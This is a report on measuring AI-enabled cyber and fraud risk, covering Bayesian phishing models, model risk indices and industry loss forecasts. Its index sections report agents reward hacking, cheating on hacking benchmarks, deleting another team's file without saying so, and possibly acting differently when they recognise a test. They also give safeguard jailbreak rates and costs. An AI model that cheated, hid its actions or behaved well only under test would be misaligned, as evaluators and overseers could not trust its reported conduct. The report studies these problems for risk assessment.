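The EU code of practice asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and accepts either a probability distribution or a risk score in words. A developer can therefore comply without calculating or publishing an expected loss. OpenAI's tiers are one company's response to the code. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* interprets California's SB 53 as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law sets a numerical level of harm but no acceptable probability.

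Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less specific. Its general framework for AI risk says that a risk may be unacceptable, for example, when "catastrophic risks are present". This gives developers little help in deciding whether a small chance of catastrophe counts. NIST's draft guidance on misuse recommends practices to developers instead of estimating the harm.

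The UK AI Security Institute has published measurements that could go into a risk model, such as its comparison of protocols non-experts wrote with and without AI. These could help a modeller estimate how many people could carry out an attack, but the modeller would need other sources for the other risk factors. None of these government documents contains a full model that connects AI's abilities to expected harm.

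### A Bayesian network for phishing

The Berkeley researchers want developers to replace yes-or-no thresholds with Bayesian networks that estimate the probability of crossing a threshold. They illustrate this with phishing because it is common and better documented than most AI-enabled threats. The final variable in their example is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

An AI that writes fluently and understands regional tone can raise the chance of that outcome by producing a more credible email, which an employee is more likely to open. The company's email filter lowers the chance by stopping some messages before anyone sees them.

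The researchers call the network illustrative, so its probabilities are not meant as estimates. They also collected studies with data that could go into such a network. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails that AI had researched and written automatically, about the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones.

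The example below combines the two click rates with invented values for everything else.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has AI that writes as well as an expert | 70% | Invented |
| Email gets past the filter | 10% | Invented |
| Employee clicks, if AI wrote the email at expert level | 54% | Experiment |
| Employee clicks, if the email is ordinary phishing | 12% | Experiment |

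The chance that an email succeeds is 10% × (70% × 54% + 30% × 12%), or about 4%. If the filter lets through 20% of expert-level emails but still only 10% of the others, the chance of success rises to about 8%. A network can represent this connection between the attacker's writing and the filter's performance.

Analysts can also use a network to infer the causes of an outcome. In the original example, if an employee has clicked, the probability that the email came from an attacker with expert-level AI rises from 70% to about 91%. An investigator could use this to decide where to look first, and a developer could see which variable matters most. If the filter let through only about 3% of emails, as Claude did in the experiment, the attack's chance of success would fall to roughly 1%.

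The measured values do not fit the diagram perfectly, because Heiding and colleagues measured clicks on links, while the outcome in the network is opening an email, which people probably do more often. Results from a single experiment may also be a poor predictor of how employees at a particular company behave.

Counts of phishing attacks have a different weakness. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, a rise of 311%. That period begins more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and the counts don't show how much of the rise was due to AI or how many attacks succeeded.

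Where data are scarce, the researchers suggest using expert judgement and counting it as a certain number of observations. For example, if an expert expects 30% of employees to click, the modeller might count this as ten observations, three of them clicks. If 54 of 100 employees then click in a trial, the combined estimate is 57 out of 110, or about 52%. The expert's view matters a great deal at first and much less once good data arrive. The choice of ten is also a judgement, and with a weight of 100 the estimate would be 42%.

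The Berkeley researchers prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation typically needs historical data. But SaferAI ran its simulations on ranges that experts estimated, and networks also need expert judgement where data are missing.

To estimate expected harm from opened emails, the network would need the number of emails and the loss per success. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and related deception in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. This is probably a poor estimate of the loss per success, since some victims lose nothing and others suffer a ransomware attack or a fraud that the FBI may count separately.

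The researchers propose testing a finished network on later events. In 2025, for example, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in about a month, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A modeller who already knows about these attacks could easily build a network that appears to predict them, so forecasting incidents that have not yet happened would be a much better test.

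## Indices that score each new AI model for risk

A one-off risk model describes AI at the time of the modelling, or a hypothetical level of ability. SaferAI's estimates for the best AI of October 2025, for example, are already a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. A recurring index scores each new AI model on the same tests and lists the results together, so readers can follow a trend. Most indices do not estimate how much harm will result.

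Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report for the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, developers assess their own models without a common standard or independent verification, and one-off tests by outsiders don't track changes over time. The platform covers models from 15 leading developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

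Covering many developers matters because an attacker can choose which model to use. If fourteen developers strengthen their safeguards and the fifteenth releases a capable model with none, the average score improves even though attackers are better off. Changes in the score of the most dangerous available model are therefore usually more informative about misuse than changes in the average. Averages are more useful for judging the industry's habits, which some publishers assess directly, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does by grading companies rather than models.

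### Coloured zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory places models in coloured zones, using a method it developed with Concordia AI. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to one. Each scenario specifies where people use the model, where the threat comes from and which model abilities enable it.

| Zone | What the developer should do |
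|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development or deployment until the risk is low enough |

Like developers' capability thresholds, the zones help people decide what to do but leave out a lot of detail. A model could become much more capable without leaving the yellow zone, and two nearly identical models could fall in different zones.

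The laboratory also changes its tests between reports. The February edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), looks at AI agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and at agents that take part in online communities. It also proposes ways to reduce the risks, including a method for fixing more software flaws. The new tests cover dangers that hardly existed a year earlier, but they make the trend harder to read, because a model family that moves from green to yellow between editions may have become more dangerous or may have faced a harder test.

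### Combining ability and safeguards

The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do and how often its safeguards block harmful requests. The table shows scores for two invented models. Model A can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its safeguards block 50% of harmful requests. Model B can complete 90% of the tasks, and its safeguards block 80% of the requests.

| Formula | Model A | Model B |
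|---|---|---|
| Ability × share of requests not blocked | 60% × 50% = 30% | 90% × 20% = 18% |
| Average of ability and share not blocked | 55% | 55% |
| Ability alone | 60% | 90% |

Model A looks more dangerous on the first formula, the two tie on the second, and Model B looks more dangerous on the third. The first formula is reasonable if the attacker cannot bypass the safeguards. Ability alone is a better measure for a model that anyone can download, because a skilled user can remove its safeguards. If an index publishes only a total, readers have to accept its assumption about the attacker.

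### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, an American consulting and technology company, built an index that mainly measures ability. For Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its researchers tested nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued commands one at a time, without any supporting software. Booz Allen gave it two scores:

- **Vulnerability research.** The model looks for flaws in two compiled programs without seeing their source code. One is a small program with a planted flaw, and the other is a large library, in real use, with a genuine flaw that nobody had reported.
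- **Intrusion.** The model tries to break into a defended test network and take full control of it, once with stolen login details and once without. Booz Allen scored how far it got from network and security logs, so a model could not earn points by claiming success.

The index is the average of a model's scores for vulnerability research and intrusion. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, so its index is 80. The next table shows the top nine scores recalculated with different weights.

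| Model | Vulnerability research | Intrusion | Published index | Intrusion counts for 75% | Vulnerability research counts for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | 83 | 77 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | 52 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | 50 | 43 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | 47 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | 42 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | 43 | 29 |
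| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | 34 | 40 | 29 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 29 | 36 | 33 | 34 | 31 |

Mythos ranks first under any weighting because it scores highest on both parts, intrusion and vulnerability research. The middle of the ranking depends much more on the weights. Muse Spark and Kimi K3 tie in the published index, but Kimi K3 falls to eighth if intrusion counts for 75% of the score and ranks fourth if vulnerability research does.

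Equal weights don't suit any particular attack. Someone modelling GovAI's computer worm scenario would give most of the weight to vulnerability research, since Halstead and Righetti think that exploits for unknown flaws are what lone hackers lack. The intrusion score is more relevant for a ransomware gang that buys stolen passwords.

The vulnerability research score is also hard to interpret. Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, and that nine leading models scored zero on the real one. Tests with these results should not separate models very well, yet the published scores range from 0 to 74, with eight models at 0. The report does not explain how the two results are combined into one score.

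Some of the conclusions in Booz Allen's report also don't match its numbers. For example, it found "no substantial differentiation" between American and Chinese models, but the American models average 38 on its index and the Chinese models average 19.

### How the Cyber Weapon Index has changed

Booz Allen released the first ranking in its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) on 2 September and soon reissued the report with an addendum. It left the original text unchanged as a baseline and added results for newer models, which replace the first ranking where noted. By 28 October, the index had grown from 18 models to 30. Among the added models, Claude Opus 5 ranked first, GPT-6.1 Sol fourth and Ember-1 fifth.

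Models are clearly becoming more capable. In Booz Allen's first ranking, only Mythos could carry out a whole intrusion under both conditions. In October, the company counted three models at what it calls "autonomous frontier capability". It had predicted in the original report that within six months most models would be able to complete a whole intrusion, so early 2027 will be a fair time to check.

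A country's models can improve even as they fall in the rankings. Chinese models held three of the top ten places in the first ranking and only one in October. Over the same period, the best Chinese intrusion score, which measures how well a model breaks into the test network, rose from 47 to 70. Chinese models fell because new American models ranked above them.

The top of the intrusion scale may already be too low. Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without login details, but the highest American intrusion score in October was still 86, the same as Mythos's original score. Once a model always reaches the last stage, the next one may be faster, cheaper or harder to detect without scoring much higher.

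Safeguards affect this index only through refusals. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks where Booz Allen had no specially authorised account. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk, but its published formula has no term for refusals. If a refusal counts as zero for intrusion, a model with 60 for vulnerability research would get an index score of 30, the same score as a model that attempted everything and did badly. The two models would pose very different risks if someone bypassed the first one's refusals. Booz Allen also points out that models that refuse to attack still help find the flaws that make an attack possible.

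### The model ranked fifteenth

The most damaging criticism of the ranking comes from Booz Allen's own experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked fifteenth, with 13 points. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that it rivalled Mythos, which had 80, when the company gave it an attack harness (software that connects a model to tools and memory and keeps it on task).

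Booz Allen does not dispute this, and says people should assess the whole system of model, harness and tools rather than focus on the ranking. It tested the models without a harness to compare their own abilities, which is a sensible way to compare models, but criminals have no reason to avoid using a harness. For estimating risk, the score without one is therefore closer to a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the model. How much more an attacker could do with a harness is unknown for most of the models listed. Booz Allen had not tested the Chinese and freely downloadable models with optimised harnesses.

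### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, covers 78 models, and reports each test separately, which avoids much of the weighting problem. Two of the benchmarks measure how often attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed in getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task.

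*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
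|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These three models rank in the same order on every measure, so no choice of weights could change their ranking. Weights would still change the size of the gap, since Neon's rate is ten times Astra's for cheating but only about twice Astra's for biological safeguards. A fair total for all the models would be difficult to calculate because Gray Swan has not run every test on every model, and lists 16 results for Astra but eight for Neon.

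The tracker is too new to have a long record, but it includes older models. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, compared with 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates suggest rapid improvement at Google, though possible differences in the models' size and purpose might explain part of the gap.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. The argument is plausible but needs to be tested by comparing the same models on both kinds of task. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger, because an agent may have more to gain from cheating on difficult tasks.

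### Why a point is not a probability or a loss

Booz Allen awards points for progress through an intrusion, so Mythos's score of 80 does not mean that 80% of its attacks would succeed, or that it is about six times as dangerous as a model that scores 13. The last few points could matter more than all the others, because the harm may come almost entirely at the end of an intrusion. If stealing or encrypting data requires control of the whole network, a model that always stops one stage short scores high but does little damage by itself.

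An index also covers only part of the common formula for expected harm. The intrusion score has some bearing on the probability that an attempt succeeds, at least against networks like Booz Allen's, but not on the number of attackers, the number of attempts they make or the harm per success. To convert the score into dollars of expected harm, a modeller would need expert estimates like SaferAI's.

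Gray Swan's percentages are closer to probabilities, but they estimate only the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards in a test, not the chance of harm. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would get past Astra's chemical safeguards at least once about 51% of the time and Neon's about 95% of the time, so a fourfold difference per attempt would shrink to less than twofold. In practice, some requests may never work, and a developer might block the account long before the fiftieth attempt. An attacker who succeeded would still have to use the answer to make a weapon.

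FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The scores are attackers' costs in dollars, not losses from attacks, so a higher score is better. In the first test, in July 2026, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A modeller could use these costs to estimate how many attackers have access to a model's full abilities, a factor that SaferAI left out. For example, the amateur fraudster in SaferAI's risk modelling has up to $1,000, which would be enough to break the safeguards of two of the four models.

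The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimates how many months the best freely downloadable model lags behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer exercises. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap is an estimate of how soon attackers will be able to run models as capable as today's best on their own computers, beyond the reach of a developer's safeguards, but not of how many attackers will do so.

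### When the score moves for other reasons

Tests can go from too hard to too easy in one generation of models. AISI recently built its most difficult cyber range, a simulated corporate network for practising attacks, and OpenAI's newest models beat it in the first round (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

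An index based on this range alone would have jumped from 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 for GPT-6.2 Astra and then stayed there. It would not have shown how close GPT-5.6 Sol was to passing or how much more GPT-6.2 Astra could do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0 on this range but placed third in Booz Allen's first ranking because the tests differ in difficulty.

Publishers can replace a test once models score near the top of its scale, but the old and new scores are then not comparable. Gray Swan, for example, has a version 2.0 of its benchmark for prompt injection, a way of hijacking an agent through instructions hidden in what it reads. One solution is to run both versions on several of the same models. If models that scored 90 on the old test score 40 on the new one, readers can see that the drop doesn't mean models have become safer. This works poorly when all the available models are at the top of the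 old scale.

Cheating can raise a model's ability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked each run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes, for example by finding a published solution online. Without the cheated passes, the average falls to 26.1%. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced cheating overall but made four models cheat more.

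Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST review that detected it in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, one of the two benchmarks SaferAI used. NIST cautions that its detection tool may miss cases, and AISI treats its own results on cheating as lower bounds for the same reason. Differences in the tasks and in how easily models could reach the internet may also explain some of the gap. A trend in scores could therefore partly reflect changes in how often models cheat, unless the publisher checks the runs the same way each time.

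Scores for behaviour have the opposite problem if models recognise a test. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises three-quarters of the test scenarios, its measured rate is 5%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the rate falls to 1%. The index would show a fivefold improvement even though the agent still cheats in 20% of ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that models can't memorise them from training data, but a model could still detect that a scenario looks artificial.

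### Publishers with something to sell

Booz Allen (2026) announced its index in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a product meant to defend networks against autonomous AI attackers. The report urges organisations to adopt defences of this kind "today" and says that, in the company's own tests, they cut attackers' success by more than 95%. It also calls for a national programme to test AI models and for binding security deadlines for critical infrastructure, both of which could bring work to Booz Allen, which serves the US government. The company published both parts of every score in the first ranking, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with different weights, but checking the scores themselves would require the test network and the two programs.

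Some of the companies Gray Swan scores are also its customers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers AI developers outside testing rigorous enough to cite when they release a model. Poor public scores could attract developers who want help, but could also annoy existing clients. Gray Swan has an independence policy, invites people to report errors and lets anyone reuse its data. But its test questions are private, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are fair to every developer. A government institute or a university could check a sample of the questions in confidence, without showing it to the companies being tested.

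## Industry projections of losses from AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime

The most widely quoted forecasts of AI-enabled crime also come from companies with a commercial interest, mainly consultancies and insurers. These forecasts are hard to compare with recorded losses, even though they are often in dollars rather than points. Most of the dollar totals cover all fraud or all cybercrime, and nobody knows what share of it AI causes.

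### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable annual fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023 (Tech Brew, *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts*, 7 June 2024).

Deloitte started from the 26 types of fraud that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tracks. It scored each type for risk from generative AI and assumed a growth rate for each until 2027 in conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. It relied on past trends and the judgement of its own fraud specialists. Deloitte's note on its method does not list the scores or growth rates, so outsiders cannot check which types of fraud contribute most to the projected losses.

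In Deloitte's conservative scenario, the cost is about $22 billion, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. The $40 billion figure is probably from the aggressive scenario, since Deloitte says the cost could be "as much as" that.

Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32% a year. At that rate, $12.3 billion would grow to about $37 billion in four years (12.3 × 1.32⁴), and reaching $40 billion would take about 34% a year. The choice of rate affects the projected total much more than this mismatch does. Growth of 20% a year would give $25.5 billion in 2027, and 45% would give $54.4 billion. The conservative scenario implies about 16%.

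### A forecast that fits the totals

The next table compares Deloitte's growth rate with the total losses that victims of internet crime reported to the FBI.

| Year | Reported to the FBI | $12.3 billion growing by 32% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | – |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | – |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $16.2 billion |
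| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $21.4 billion |
| 2026 | – | $28.3 billion |
| 2027 | – | $37.3 billion |

Deloitte's starting figure is close to the total losses reported to the FBI in 2023, whether or not they involved AI. Reported losses have also grown at close to Deloitte's projected rate so far, and by 2025 they had almost reached the conservative scenario's figure for 2027. They would have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion by 2027. If they kept growing at the 2025 rate of 26%, they would reach about $33 billion.

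The good fit of Deloitte's forecast is weak evidence about AI's effect, because reported losses were growing faster before criminals had generative AI tools. Losses rose by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. From 2022 to 2025 they rose by about 27% a year. A forecast that ignored generative AI and assumed that the earlier growth would slow somewhat could have been much the same as Deloitte's. AI may still have added to the losses, since growth could have slowed even more without it.

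Some retellings attribute the whole amount to AI. Auto Finance News writes of "losses tied to gen AI" rising from $12.3 billion, but that figure covers all the fraud reported in 2023, whether or not AI was involved. Quartz (2024) describes the figures as US banking losses, although the FBI's totals include money that individuals themselves sent to fraudsters.

Deloitte's estimate for email fraud is also easy to misread. The FBI counted 21,832 cases of business email fraud in 2022, with losses of about $2.7 billion. Deloitte estimates that "generative AI email fraud losses" could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. That implies growth of about 34% a year if Deloitte's figure covers all business email fraud, but if it covers only fraud that uses AI, the two figures measure different things and can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

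Deloitte has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on fraud. A Deloitte advisory document on digital fraud repeats the $40 billion figure and also cites a 3,100% yearly increase in fraud attempts that use generative AI. A rise from 10 attempts to 320 would be a 3,100% increase, so the percentage is of little use to a bank without the starting number. In the original article, Deloitte urges banks to hire and train staff, buy or build detection software, and work with outside technology providers. Deloitte does label the forecast a prediction, name its scenarios and acknowledge that it rests partly on judgement.

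### Cybersecurity Ventures' trillions

Cybersecurity Ventures, an American research and publishing company, produced the much larger totals often quoted in articles about cybercrime. In 2016 it predicted that cybercrime would cost the world $6 trillion a year by 2021, up from $3 trillion in 2015. In 2020 it extended the forecast to $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. It reached the new figure by assuming that losses would grow 15% a year from the $6 trillion it had predicted for 2021 (6 × 1.15⁴ ≈ 10.5), not from a measured loss.

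The company justified the growth by citing past increases, more hacking by states and organised gangs, and the rising number of systems open to attack. These are reasons to expect more cybercrime, but they do not explain why it should grow by 15% a year rather than 5% or 25%. A later forecast, of $12.2 trillion in 2031, assumes growth of only 2.5% a year. These totals do not count AI-enabled crime separately, and the first was published six years before ChatGPT was released.

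The projections also count far more than the FBI does, adding damaged data, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, investigation and recovery costs, and reputational harm to the money stolen. If the United States bore a quarter of the $10.5 trillion, roughly its share of the world economy, it would lose $2.6 trillion, over 100 times what victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Underreporting alone could explain that gap only if victims reported less than 1% of their losses, so most of the total must come from the indirect costs, which are the hardest to measure. Security companies have sponsored the company's reports, and large totals help them sell their products.

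### How much recorded fraud involves AI

In its report for 2025, the FBI published its first count of complaints that mention AI. According to PPC Land, there were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. This is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million lost. Such scams are expensive whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Dividing the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams by the 72,984 complaints listed in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives an average of about $118,000. The higher average for AI-related complaints therefore does not show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take.

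The FBI thinks its figures for AI-enabled crime may be too low. Many victims never file a complaint, because they are embarrassed or expect no help, and those who do may not know that AI was involved. The count probably captures a larger share of deepfake fraud than of fraud that uses AI to write messages or choose victims. Someone who has spoken to a fake video of their boss will probably work out afterwards how it was done, but the recipient of a well-written email can't tell from the text whether AI wrote it.

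But a complaint can mention AI even if AI did not cause the loss. The fraudster might have succeeded without it, or might have used a supposed AI company as bait for an ordinary investment scam. Suppose AI played a part in $4 billion of a year's fraud, and the same criminals would have taken $3 billion with older methods. AI then caused $1 billion of losses, so even a perfect count of fraud involving AI would overstate the marginal risk fourfold, and the total for all fraud would overstate it even more. The $893 million figure could be too low or too high.

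Underreporting distorts trends as well as totals if the share of losses that victims report changes. If that share rises from 10% to 12%, recorded losses go up by a fifth with no change in crime. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025. The average loss per complaint rose by about 7%. Most of the increase in losses therefore came from the larger number of complaints, and the totals do not show whether more people became victims or more victims reported their losses.

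Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reported that scam losses fell by roughly a quarter, from A$2.7 billion in 2023 to about A$2.0 billion in 2024, while American losses rose by a third. Criminals could use the same AI systems against both countries. The two governments count different crimes, and reporting habits may have changed, but the contrast suggests that other factors, such as how banks and governments respond, can outweigh any increase from AI in a single year.

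### What insurance claims show

Insurers have better data in some respects. They know how many customers they cover, so they can calculate how often attacks lead to losses, and they usually investigate a loss before paying for it.

The cyber insurer Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses records from more than 110,000 policyholders to identify where AI has driven up the company's claims and where it has not yet done so. It also considers which stages of an attack criminals still carry out by hand, and for how long. Underhill (2026) reported in *Coalition* in November that the company thinks claims and premiums could rise as email compromise and financial fraud become more frequent.

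Woods (2026) writes in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* that the overall frequency of claims stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. The exception is business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into a company's email account. Claims for it became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and were still increasing in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI is contributing, because it can write the messages, steal login details and search the inbox for valuable information, which used to take a lot of manual work.

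One of Woods's examples is EvilTokens, a service that rents out AI-enabled phishing tools. It emerged in February 2026, so it cannot explain the rise in claims in late 2025, though it may help explain why they kept rising. Woods also describes a case that clearly involved AI, in which an employee sent $190,000 to Hong Kong after a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive. One case shows that the method works, but not how common it is.

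Email compromise made up 31% of Coalition's claims in 2025, fraudulent transfers 27% and ransomware 21%, according to Business Insurance's *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* (2026). A 30% rise in email compromise claims alone would therefore increase the total number of claims by only about 9%.

In 2025, claim frequency rose 3%, to 1.54 per 100 policyholders, and the average loss per claim fell 19%, to $116,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about $1,800 per policyholder, roughly 17% less than the year before. This decline is hard to reconcile with a large increase in damage from AI so far.

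A 19% fall to $116,000 in 2025 implies that the average loss in 2024 was about $143,000, but Coalition had reported only $115,000 for 2024 a year earlier. It may have raised the 2024 figure as slow claims were settled. If it raises the 2025 figure by as much, the fall will disappear.

Coalition's customers are also not typical. They are businesses, whereas many of the FBI's complainants are individuals. Coalition scans its customers' systems and warns them about weaknesses, and it advertises that they make 73% fewer claims. Its claims could therefore understate the damage AI is doing to firms with poor security and no insurance.

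### Insurers' expectations after Claude Mythos

In April 2026, just after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, insurers began publishing views on how such systems would affect claims, but few gave numerical estimates.

Coalition's *After Mythos* argues that many weaker attackers will gain a lot from AI, and that the most capable will gain less than the headlines suggested. Breaking into a well-protected system used to take weeks of skilled work, so criminals ignored victims who could not pay enough to justify the effort. If AI does most of that work, a regional hospital or a mid-sized manufacturer becomes worth attacking. Coalition therefore expects more incidents of medium severity. SaferAI's simulated experts likewise expected most of the additional ransomware groups to attack small firms.

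Coalition also argues that criminals may limit their attacks because they still need to launder money and avoid the police, and attacking everyone at once would attract attention. It does not forecast losses, and says it cannot predict whether insurers will raise prices, whether the largest risks will move to specialists and governments, or whether defenders will adopt AI faster than attackers. It is more confident that the most successful insurers will be those that monitor their customers continuously, a service Coalition sells.

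CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, did publish probabilities. They concern the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives these chances that the ratio will exceed an insurer's plan over a year:

| Rise in the loss ratio | Chance | Extra claims per $1 billion of premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 25% | $100 million |
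| 20 percentage points | 10% | $200 million |
| 30 percentage points | Low single digits | $300 million |

The last row has a precedent in 2019, when the average loss ratio of US cyber insurers rose by 30 percentage points after criminals began renting out ransomware and a serious flaw called BlueKeep came to light. The industry fully recognised the change only when companies published their results early the next year.

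The probabilities in the table come from the existing settings of CyberCube's model, which allow for sudden changes of any kind, so the table is not an estimate of what Mythos adds. CyberCube calls Mythos a good reason to review those settings. A Casualty Actuarial Society article similarly suggests that actuaries may want to revisit their assumptions about how often attacks occur. To isolate AI's effect, CyberCube would have to run its model twice, with and without the new capabilities, and publish the difference.

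Loss ratios also rise when insurance gets cheaper. An insurer that pays $60 million in claims on $100 million of premiums has a ratio of 60%. If competition forces it to cut prices by 10%, the ratio rises to 67% with no more attacks than before. CyberCube's probabilities exclude this effect, but a real insurer's results would include it. *US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists* (Rosanes, 2026) contrasts the 26% rise in the FBI's total with the continuing fall in insurance prices. Falling prices could mean that insurers are not worried about AI, or only that they are competing hard for customers.

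The insurer At-Bay (2026) writes that AI "could mean a 10X expansion" of attackers' capabilities. It gives no unit for capabilities, so nobody could check the forecast. Even if attackers could do ten times as much work, their victims' losses would not necessarily grow tenfold.

*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks and does not sell insurance or fraud detection. Yong calls frontier AI a "game changer" because it reduces the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires, and adds that defenders can use it to find flaws and respond to incidents faster. The paper supports the industry's basic premise but, like Google DeepMind's estimates of attack costs, it concerns the difficulty of attacks rather than the resulting losses.

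### Why claims rarely identify AI

*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but that it does not make the top 20 in claims data. Confirmed AI losses are still fairly low and include both attacks and mistakes by a company's own AI. Allianz thinks these losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", because insurers file most AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and few insurers have a system for recording AI's role.

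This explanation is plausible, but it would be consistent with almost any number of hidden losses. Allianz also has a financial interest in the answer, since it sells the policies that would cover those losses.

The insurer HSB doubts that AI-powered attacks can be clearly separated from other cyberattacks. *You can’t really separate them* (Snape, 2026) reports its case for treating AI-powered attacks as part of ordinary cyber insurance. This makes sense for customers, who need the same payment whether or not the thief used AI. But claim files may then never record whether AI was used, which modellers need to know to estimate losses from AI-enabled attacks.

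CyberCube has since proposed a framework for measuring insurance losses from AI, a grid of six kinds of event and eleven kinds of policy. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, notes that the company left all 66 cells blank for insurers to mark as covered, unclear or excluded. Filling them in would establish which policy covers a loss, but not whether the loss would have happened without AI. To estimate that, insurers would also need to record how the criminal got in and compare similar attacks with and without AI. If they only add an AI checkbox to the claim form, the first rise in recorded AI losses may reflect staff ticking the box more consistently.

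## How the models compare and how reviewers judge them as a group

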